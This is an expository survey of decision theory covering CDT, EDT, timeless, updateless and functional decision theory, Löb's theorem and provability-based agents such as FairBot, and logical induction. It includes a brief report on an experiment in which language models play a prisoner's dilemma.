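In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher argued that a deterministic machine can still make choices. It does so if it represents several possible acts, works out what would follow from each, and on that basis does the one it prefers. Drescher thought an agent could choose an act because she would reach her goal if she did it, even if the act would not cause that result. He therefore favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

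Yudkowsky and Soares credit him with a harder version, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in its box only after predicting that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent does see both full, by CDT's formula she should take both, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. By EDT's formula she should too, because her act can't be evidence about money she can already see. An EDT agent who knew this in advance would pay for a blindfold, because otherwise the predictor would probably leave the million-dollar box empty.

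Once the agent has looked, leaving the $1,000 behind gains it nothing. But the million is nearly always there for people who would leave the $1,000 and nearly always missing for people who would take it. Drescher's case therefore separates the question of which act is best at that point from the question of which response is best to have.

### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed his *timeless decision theory* (TDT) on the online forum LessWrong before he published a full account in 2010. He added a node to the causal graph to represent the abstract computation that the agent runs. To evaluate an act, the agent sets this node instead of the act itself, so everything else that depends on the computation changes too.

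In one argument, Yudkowsky considered a CDT agent who is offered two binding contracts. The Newcomb contract commits her to take one box and takes effect before the predictor makes a prediction. The smoking contract commits her not to smoke, in a world where smoking is harmless but shares a cause with cancer. She would sign the Newcomb contract, because it makes the million more likely, and reject the smoking contract, because it would not improve her health. He concluded that the two problems differ in a way that matters to the decision, although CDT's formula treats them alike. A causal theorist can answer that the Newcomb contract causes the prediction, while the later choice of boxes does not.

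A TDT agent still updates on what she observes before she chooses. Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to March 2009, shows why this matters. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

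| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, a CDT, EDT or TDT agent would commit to paying, because paying is the better policy on average even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time. But once she has updated on heads, she gives tails probability zero and sees only a loss of $100, so she refuses.

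In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) designed an agent that pays. Dai asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, with access to its own source code and an input containing all its memories and observations. The world is a program that runs S at certain points. For each possible output, S works out how the world program would run if S returned that output for the input it has received. It then returns the output with the best expected result. S also takes into account programs that never run it but contain something that must logically give the same output, such as an accurate model of S.

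In Dai's program for the mugging, the heads branch runs S, and the tails branch runs a predictor that examines S. If S returns "give $100", the agent loses $100 in the heads branch and probably gains $10,000 in the tails branch. S does not update its probabilities on how the coin landed, so both branches keep their weight of one half. Dai's idea later became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT).

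An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent has to state the probability of red before each draw. After one red ball, the best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updates. S receives the input "red" only in runs that begin with a red ball, so its answer to that input affects no other runs. Updating and not updating lead to different acts only when the response to one observation affects what happens in branches where the agent observes something else.

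Dai's first version chose an output only for the input it had received. Suppose two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must each choose A or B, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. Copy 1 can't tell whether A or B is better without knowing what the algorithm returns for the input "2". Dai's revision of 2010 therefore chooses a whole policy, such as "A for 1, B for 2". Both copies run the same search, so they settle on the same policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

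EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over the ways E in which the world programs might run. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the best policy f* before it receives any input, then returns f*(X) when it receives the input X.

In the earlier case, where a rival reads the agent's rule, UDT requires her to keep to her plan after signal 1. This resembles McClennen's resolute choice, except that a resolute agent carries out a plan she has actually made. An updateless agent pays the mugger even if she first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed. Someone who agrees that paying was the best policy can still ask why she should give weight to a branch she now knows didn't happen.

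### FDT as a procedure

FDT puts these ideas into a formula much like CDT's. The procedure takes three inputs:

- P, the agent's probabilities. They cover physical events and also the outputs of mathematical functions, so a variable for 6288 + 1048 should have most of its probability on 7336.
- G, a graph of what depends on what, including which events depend on the output of which function.
- x, what the agent has observed.

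She then does the following:

1. Find the node in G that stands for the output of this very procedure, given P, G and x.
2. For each available act a, set that node to a and recompute everything that depends on it.
3. Calculate the expected utility of the result.
4. Return the act with the highest expected utility.

Writing V for the utility of the outcome and E for an expected value, the rule is

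FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

FDT(P, G, x) can appear on both sides of the equation because on the right it only names a node in the agent's model, and she can use the name without knowing the value. A program can refer to itself in this way, much as Howard's program checks for copies of itself without containing its whole text.

CDT's formula sets the act, whereas FDT's sets the output of the function that produces the act. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action". A CDT agent also conditions her probabilities on her observation x, while an FDT agent uses x to pick which node to set. If the FDT agent sees a full box, she sets the node for her output on seeing a full box, and her model still includes the possibility that the box is empty. For the same reason, she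 pays in counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as Dai's revision does, but for simplicity they present one that chooses acts.

### Subjunctive dependence and common causes

Besides causal arrows, the graph G must represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*, the relation between two physical systems whose behaviour depends on the same computed function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a clerk writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the sum and is also an effect of the display.

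Two calculators on Earth have a common cause somewhere in the history of arithmetic. But two species at opposite ends of the universe could each invent arithmetic and build calculators, and the machines would agree on 6288 + 1048 without any shared history. By contrast, if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, painting one green leaves the other pink, even if a single batch of dye coloured both.

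A critic might reply that someone could also tamper with one display and leave the other alone. An FDT agent would agree, but she thinks of her choice as settling what the sum is, not as tampering with a display. A causal theorist who compares the choice to changing one display will reach the opposite conclusion about the twins, even if she and the FDT agent agree on every physical fact.

Accurate prediction alone doesn't establish subjunctive dependence. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because nothing she concludes could affect her eye colour. Yet they also say that if Death finds people by consulting a reliable appointment book, the entry depends on the agent's decision function, however Death got the book. These verdicts are consistent only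 if the book is reliable because of something that tracks the agent's reasoning. Entries based on eye colour would not depend on her decision function, just as the predictor's guesses don't. An FDT agent therefore needs to know how a prediction is made as well as how often such predictions are right.

There is also no full account of what would follow if a function had a different output from its actual one, and people disagree about what makes a brain run one algorithm rather than another.

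### Four cases

In the twin dilemma, the node for the agent's decision function has arrows to both twins' acts. Setting it to "cooperate" gives her 1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" gives her 1,000, so she cooperates, as an EDT agent would.

In Newcomb's problem, the node has arrows to the act and to the prediction. Setting it to "one box" makes the probability of the million 0.99, and setting it to "both" makes it 0.01. The values are 990,000 and 11,000, the same as under EDT's formula, so the agent takes one box. Even if she is almost certain that the million is already there, she should not take the extra $1,000 as well, because to consider taking both boxes she has to suppose that her function returns "both", and in that case the box is probably empty. CDT's formula leaves out the links to the twin and the predictor, so a CDT agent defects against the twin and takes both boxes in Newcomb's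 problem.

FDT and EDT recommend different choices in the *smoking lesion* problem. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, EDT calculates an expected utility of 990,000 for refraining and 11,000 for smoking, so an EDT agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking is worth 1,000 more whether or not she has the lesion.

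To apply FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the agent cannot tell whether she likes smoking, so she might be running the decision function of someone who does or of someone who doesn't. The lesion determines which function controls her act, but neither function's output affects the lesion. If p is her probability of having the lesion, setting the smoking lover's function to "smoke" leaves p unchanged and adds 1,000p to her expected utility, so she smokes.

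Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers stop using it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that worries an EDT agent would not exist. If the agent could notice her desire to smoke, the tickle defence would apply. They prefer a case in which self-knowledge does not help the agent.

Termites in the agent's house would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, who knows whether she has them, will send her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will refuse. Once she gets the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. If one house in ten has termites, someone who pays such letters loses $100,900 on average, and someone who refuses loses $100,000, because refusing doesn't cause termites.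 CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver can detect a lie 99% of the time. Being left behind would cost the agent 1,000,000. Once she reaches the city, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent sees any reason to pay. If they can foresee this, neither can honestly promise the money, and the driver will probably leave them behind. The FDT agent sets the node for her output on reaching the city:

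- pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- refuse: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

She pays, although by then she is safe and the driver can't make her. Gauthier's farmer is in a similar position when her own crops have been harvested and her neighbour's have not.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
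| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | refuse | refuse | pay |

The hitchhiker problem has the same structure as Drescher's transparent boxes, yet many people would pay the driver in the first and take both boxes in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the framing misleads them, since dying in the desert is vivid and cheating a rescuer seems wrong. One could also conclude that people pay out of gratitude or fairness, and that without these reasons they would be right to keep the money.

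An FDT agent will sometimes accept a large loss that she could easily avoid. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that publishes a secret and costs the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that she will pay. If the agent's policy is to refuse, and the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from people like her 0.09% of the time, she loses $900 on average. Paying would cost her $1,000, so she refuses. She still refuses with the demand in her hand, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her the million. (Critics of FDT sharpened this kind of case into one called Bomb.)

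### Whether CDT imagines an impossible intervention

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT agents consider the wrong possibilities. Suppose Newcomb's predictor never errs, and a CDT agent has taken both boxes and found only $1,000. If someone asks what she would have got by taking only the opaque box, she answers "nothing". She is imagining that an infallible predictor was wrong this once. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* makes the related objection that a CDT agent leaves herself out of her model of the world and treats her decision as uncaused.

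Levinstein and Soares make the charge more forceful by adding an option to Death in Damascus. The agent can climb Mount Olympus, where anyone whom Death finds may talk to the gods. Allowing for the cost of the climb, the values are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

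Both cities are better than Olympus wherever Death is, so a CDT agent won't climb it. But Death always predicts correctly, so she will get 0 in either city and would have got 500 on Olympus. An EDT agent climbs. An FDT agent does too, because she considers only the cases in which Death is where she is.

The complaint about uncaused decisions applies only to versions of CDT that use do(a), not to the one that averages over hypotheses about what is already in the box. Part of the criticism still applies to the averaging version, because an agent who follows it gives weight to combinations that a perfect predictor never allows, such as taking both boxes and finding the million.

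However, an FDT agent also supposes something impossible, since her decision function has only one output for a given input and she has to imagine it returning another. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but reply that if determinism makes control over a function a delusion, control over an act is equally a delusion. They add that agents who imagine different outputs end up richer, which returns the dispute to whether it matters that one-boxers end up rich.

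### FDT as a search over programs

A restatement of June 2026 replaces the graph with two programs. A policy takes observations and returns acts. An environment takes a policy, runs it wherever the policy matters, and returns a utility. The rule is to try every policy in the environment and pick the one with the highest result:

best policy = the policy with the highest Environment(policy)

For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the environment has three steps:

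1. Run the policy. If it returns "one box", put a million in the opaque box.
2. Run the policy again to get the agent's act.
3. Return the money in the boxes she takes.

The policy "one box" yields 1,000,000 and "both" yields 1,000. The twin dilemma also runs the policy twice, once for each player. To get CDT's answer, one adds an instruction after step 2 that replaces the agent's act with something the predictor could not foresee, as a cosmic ray might by striking a computer at the right moment. If the policy returns "one box" and the added instruction changes this to "both", the agent gets 1,001,000.

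This makes subjunctive dependence as easy to understand as a program that runs the same subroutine twice. Someone who is choosing a policy and accepts the three steps as a complete description of the world has no reason to prefer "both". Unlike Russell and Subramanian's environments, this environment responds to more than the agent's acts.

Whoever writes the environment has to decide in advance where it runs the policy. A twin runs the policy, but a predictor who looks at eye colour does not. The answer is unclear for a predictor who works from a few pages of notes, and the search doesn't settle it. The search still faces the complaint about uncaused decisions. It intervenes on the policy instead of the act, feeding each policy into the environment from outside, so nothing in the environment explains why the agent has the policy she has. A causal theorist can also accept the calculation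 as advice to a designer, just as she accepts program equilibrium.

The search also does not account for the computation it requires. There may be infinitely many policies to try, and two agents that search this way may simulate each other forever, as Binmore's machines would.

### Two experiments from 2026

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program that chooses policies in Newcomb's problem. An *infra-Bayesian* agent keeps a set of hypotheses, some without probabilities, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case. Unlike the minimaxer who starts afresh after each signal, it records how its plan would have done in the branches that its observations have ruled out. With the losses in the earlier example of acts a, b and c, it would still choose a after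 signal 1, because it counts the risk of the whole plan, which is at most 1 with a and as much as 4.6 with c.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, one-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the agent one-boxed above that point and two-boxed below it.

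The agent had nothing to learn, because Aryal and colleagues had already put the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy into its model. They say the agent takes one box for the right reason, whereas an EDT agent does so for the wrong one, but counting choices can't show the reasons for them. In their simulation the predictor reads the agent's policy, so the policy causes the prediction, and a causal theorist choosing a policy for this environment would make the same choice. The experiment shows that the program calculates correctly, but it doesn't support any theory of what an agent should do once the prediction is fixed.

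Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a single prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar their opponent was. The similarity score ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, with ten decisions sampled at each step. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80% but in none at 100%. With so few samples, any single percentage may be far from the true rate, but the change from never to always cooperating is too large to be chance.

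The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff. As the score rose, more of them wrote that similar players would choose alike, while GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the opponent as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Both sides of the dispute between EDT and CDT therefore appear in the models' reasoning. Kundu and colleagues do not claim that this settles how an ideal agent should choose, and they point out that a causal theorist would defect at any score. The results concern behaviour, and the models may be repeating arguments from their training data.

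The models that cooperate also do not appear to be following FDT. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the similarity score came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, except when the score was 100%. An FDT agent would ignore them all, because matching dice rolls, like matching eye colours, are not evidence that two players are running the same computation.

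## Agents that prove theorems about themselves, from 2010

An agent that chooses the output of its own algorithm has to work out what would follow from each possible output. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote on LessWrong, suggested that it could do this by searching for proofs. The agent is a program A, and the world is a program U that runs A and returns a utility. Claims about what the two programs return are claims of arithmetic, so a proof can connect an output of A to the utility U returns. This is the most literal form of the logical version of the descriptive reading, since the agent derives sentences about itself and acts on them.

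### Searching for the best provable result

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a simple program of this kind in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. It uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express claims about programs and proofs. The program has a list of acts and a list of possible utilities, and A() stands for its own output.

1. Take the highest utility u on the list.
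2. For each act a, check whether Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = a, then U() = u".
3. If it does, return that act and stop.
4. If it does so for no act, go to the next utility and repeat step 2.
5. If the list runs out, return a default act.

In one example, a researcher has a copy of the agent's code and a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only after working out from the code that the agent will pay. The possible results, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The agent first looks for a proof that it gets 0 if it pays. There is none, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It then looks for a proof that it gets 0 if it refuses. It finds one, because the researcher's prediction depends on the same code, and so it refuses.

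This agent can identify its copies without being told where they are. If the world program contains a twin written in another language, a proof that the twin returns the same output is enough, whereas FDT needs a graph that already shows the link. However, no program can carry out step 2 in general, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. Soares and Fallenstein therefore offer the procedure as a definition of the best choice. A working version would have to limit the length of the proofs.

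### Löb's theorem

The actions of such agents often depend on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that Peano arithmetic can prove "if C is provable, then C" only when it can also prove the sentence C itself. To show that C is provable, it is therefore enough to prove "if C is provable, then C".

The argument uses a self-referential sentence L, built by a standard construction to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then C". It assumes that Peano arithmetic proves "if C is provable, then C".

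1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then C" is provable too, since the two are equivalent.
2. Whenever a sentence has a proof, one can also prove that it has one. So "L is provable" is provable, and together with step 1 this makes C provable.
3. By the assumption, C is then true. So if L is provable, then C.
4. But that is L, so L now has a proof.
5. L is therefore provable, and by step 3 it follows that C.

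Peano arithmetic can carry out every step, so it proves C.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent A() may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The world program U() returns 5 if A() = 5 and 10 if A() = 10. Suppose the agent looks for a proof of any sentence of the form "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

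This looks safe, but the agent takes the $5. Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
3. U() is then 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A() = 10 is false. In ordinary logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever its "then" part, so the second half of S is true as well.
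5. So if S is provable, S is true. Peano arithmetic can establish this from the code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent has made no mistake in logic, and S is true. But the claim that taking the $10 yields nothing is true only because the agent doesn't take it. To compare acts, an agent needs a different meaning of "if" from the one used in mathematical proofs, and conditional probabilities may not capture that meaning either.

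Slepnev and other contributors to LessWrong repaired the agent with an extra rule, which they called playing chicken. The agent first checks, for each act, whether there is a proof that it will not do that act. If it finds one, it does the act at once. Peano arithmetic would then prove both that the agent doesn't do the act and, from the code, that it does. So if the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists, and the agent cannot prove in advance which act it will choose.

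In the five-and-ten problem, the rule blocks step 2. Peano arithmetic also proves from the world program that if A() = 10, then U() = 10. Together with S, this implies that A() is not 10. So if S were provable, the agent would find a proof that it won't take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10.

Soares and Fallenstein's program has similar protection without the extra rule. When it returns an act because of a proof that "if it returns this act, it gets u", the "if" part is true, so it gets u, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. It would already have returned any act with a provably better result. But this protection does not extend to judging other programs. Suppose another program always returns "low", when "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Peano arithmetic proves that this program never returns "medium", and therefore that if it returns "medium",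 it earns 3. Someone who used the search to advise this program might recommend "medium".

The chicken rule has limits too. If the agent checks only proofs up to some length, it has to check longer proofs about its own act than about utility, because the step from S to "A() is not 10" makes the proof a little longer. Even with no limit on proof length, the rule doesn't prevent every false alarm. In Troll Bridge, a problem Abram Demski described in 2019, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for staying where it is and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge while it crosses. The troll does this if and only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose that T is provable and the agent crosses anyway. It must have found either a proof that it wouldn't cross or a proof that crossing yields more than −10. The second proof, combined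 with T, implies that the agent doesn't cross, so in both cases Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross. But it does cross, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that T is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem T is provable. The agent therefore stays where it is, although nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent and would expect the bridge to be safe.

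An agent can also lose by proving too much about others. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a person and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent predicts people very well, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

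### Cooperation between programs that differ

Löb's theorem causes the trouble with the $10 bill, but it can also make programs cooperate. Programs that cooperate by comparing code stop cooperating if someone changes a single character. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

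Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The same ambiguity was the trouble with Rubinstein's rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates". Suppose two programmers have each written a FairBot in a different language. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

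1. If A is provable, the second program finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, both are true.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true, and Peano arithmetic can establish this from the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates. No matching argument leads to defection, because each program defects only if its search fails and never acts on a proof that the other will defect. The two FairBots can use different axioms, as long as both sets include enough arithmetic for this argument. They also don't need unlimited time. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can only write and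 check proofs of limited length.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although it could safely defect. PrudentBot corrects this with a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The table shows each row program's move against each column program.

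| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| DefectBot | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| FairBot | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

Danielson's conditional and reciprocal cooperators made the same moves in his tournament. Barasz and colleagues show how such programs can depend on each other's choices without simulating each other forever.

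PrudentBot's second test needs a stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom for this test. Barasz and colleagues also prove that a program of this type cannot replace the test with a closer examination of how its opponent treats it. If the program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does, so the program can distinguish the two only by checking how they treat another program.

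Gauthier's complaint about the reciprocal cooperator also applies to PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot by describing a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it won't, whatever she does. One can set out the payoffs as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by infecting her friends. The example shows that one shouldn't cooperate with everything that fits the payoff table. It is less useful for deciding how to treat a person who always cooperates, because that person's interests may matter for other reasons.

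As in Anderlini's theorem, no program does best against every opponent, since an opponent may cooperate with every other program and defect against that one. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which both defect against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues hope that such opponents are rare, but have no formal way to exclude them.

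They answer "in a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. People and firms cannot read each other's code. FairBot also has no utilities and makes no choices. Its programmer fixed the rule, and a causal theorist could submit it for the same reason that she would submit a program that compares code. A program discussed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) comes closer to deliberating, because it looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. Two copies cooperate by the same argument, with "A if and only if B" in place of "A and B". But this program doesn't compare utilities either, and it cooperates once it has proved that one conditional.

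### A market in unproved sentences

An agent that relies on proofs is helpless when it can't prove what an act would lead to. It needs probabilities, including for mathematical claims it hasn't had time to settle. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such claims when they are true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A sentence can't be less probable than one that implies it, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit.

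Their alternative treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent's probability for the sentence on a given day is the share's price that day. Every day a slow process adds newly proved theorems to a list. *Traders* are programs that buy or sell shares based on the prices so far. Each assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed so far gives a possible value for a trader's holdings. A trader *exploits* the market if the lowest of these values never falls below some fixed amount while the highest grows without limit.

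The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that the exact limit isn't essential.

Suppose an agent knows a program will print either 0 or 1, but has not run it, and prices both "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe only $1. If the agent kept making this mistake about one program after another, the trader's gains would have no limit. So a logical inductor has to learn that such prices should add up to $1, even for programs that nobody has run. If no efficient program can predict the distant digits of π, the inductor's price for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

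Ramsey's argument about bets counts against even someone who loses only because the bookmaker knows more mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues set a weaker standard, which excuses losses that no efficient strategy could cause, and prove that a computable agent can meet it. Their algorithm considers more traders each day, combines their orders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

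Such prices exist only if small changes in price lead to small changes in what traders order. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true at 40 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 60 cents, so they should sell. If they switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they would want to trade at every price. If their orders shrink smoothly as the price approaches 50 cents, there is a price at which they neither buy nor sell. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction in a similar way, by answering some questions at random.

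An agent of this kind can assign probabilities to its own output even though the output depends on them, and it doesn't need to play chicken to avoid contradiction. It can also estimate an act's utility by conditioning on the sentence "A() = a". But that applies EDT's formula to mathematical sentences, and Soares and Fallenstein had already warned that this would bring back EDT's problems. An agent that works out what it will do gives every other act a probability of nearly zero, and its estimates for those acts then depend on whatever could make it do something so unlikely.

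The agent with the two bills may be almost sure it will take the $5. It may also think that if it took the $10, there would be a 90% chance that a cosmic ray had damaged its memory, which would cost $8 to repair. The expected value of taking the $10 is then 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $10 = $2.80, so the agent takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, it doesn't get the evidence it needs to correct its estimate.

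An agent could occasionally choose at random to find out what every act is worth. This works for the bills but fails for twins who use separate dice. Suppose that both normally defect, but each cooperates at random 1% of the time. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. When one twin cooperates, the other is still 99% likely to defect, so cooperating looks worth 0.03 and defecting 1.03, and both go on defecting. If they used the same dice, cooperating would look worth 3 and defecting 1. Random choices show what happens when a random device overrides the algorithm, but the twins need to know what happens when the algorithm itself returns "cooperate".

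Garrabrant and colleagues do not present logical induction as a method of making decisions. Their algorithm does not select which questions to work on, and it wastes computing resources. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, so the probabilities it assigns may be bad for a very long time. The researchers also say that a good reasoner should give reasonable answers about what would follow if something impossible were true, but they leave it unclear whether their algorithm does.

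### Supposing that a function returns something else

FDT is meant to avoid these difficulties by setting the output of the agent's function directly. The agent then has to evaluate a *counterpossible*, a conditional with an impossible "if" part, for every act except the one the function actually returns. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no full account of how to do this.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that the most natural account would ruin the theory. He tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If one truth of arithmetic fails, he reasons, then either all of mathematics is different or, since anything follows from a contradiction, every proposition is true. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, either way the world would have no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. An agent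 that compared its possible outputs this way would always rate its actual output highest, because every other output would imply a world with nothing of value.

FDT's formula, however, relies on a graph rather than on the closest world. If arrows run from the sum to the displays of two calculators, and none run to atoms, then setting the sum to 3159 changes only the displays. People sometimes reason selectively like this. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false may name a particular consequence about elliptic curves, rather than answer that everything would follow.

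But someone still has to decide how far the change extends. If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, then presumably 1048 + 6288 would be too. If 6289 + 1048 would then be 3160, the next sum changes as well, and eventually all of arithmetic does. If it wouldn't, the agent needs a reason for the change to stop there. MacAskill's objection doesn't refute FDT, but it shows that the graph needs a principle for drawing its arrows, and nobody has supplied one.

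*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) raises further problems. An agent who supposes that her function returns "both boxes" presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms imply that the function doesn't return "both boxes", so her probabilities become incoherent. It is also unclear what she may hold fixed. If FDT in fact takes one box in Newcomb's problem and pays the driver in the desert, an agent who supposes that it takes both boxes may or may not be allowed to assume that it still pays the driver. If she isn't, she could end up taking one box because of what would happen in the desert.

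He asks why Yudkowsky and Soares chose an impossible supposition at all. The agent could suppose instead that she is *the kind of agent who chooses A* in this problem. There are possible agents of that kind, so the supposition is an ordinary one. (Schwarz does not accept FDT even in this form.)

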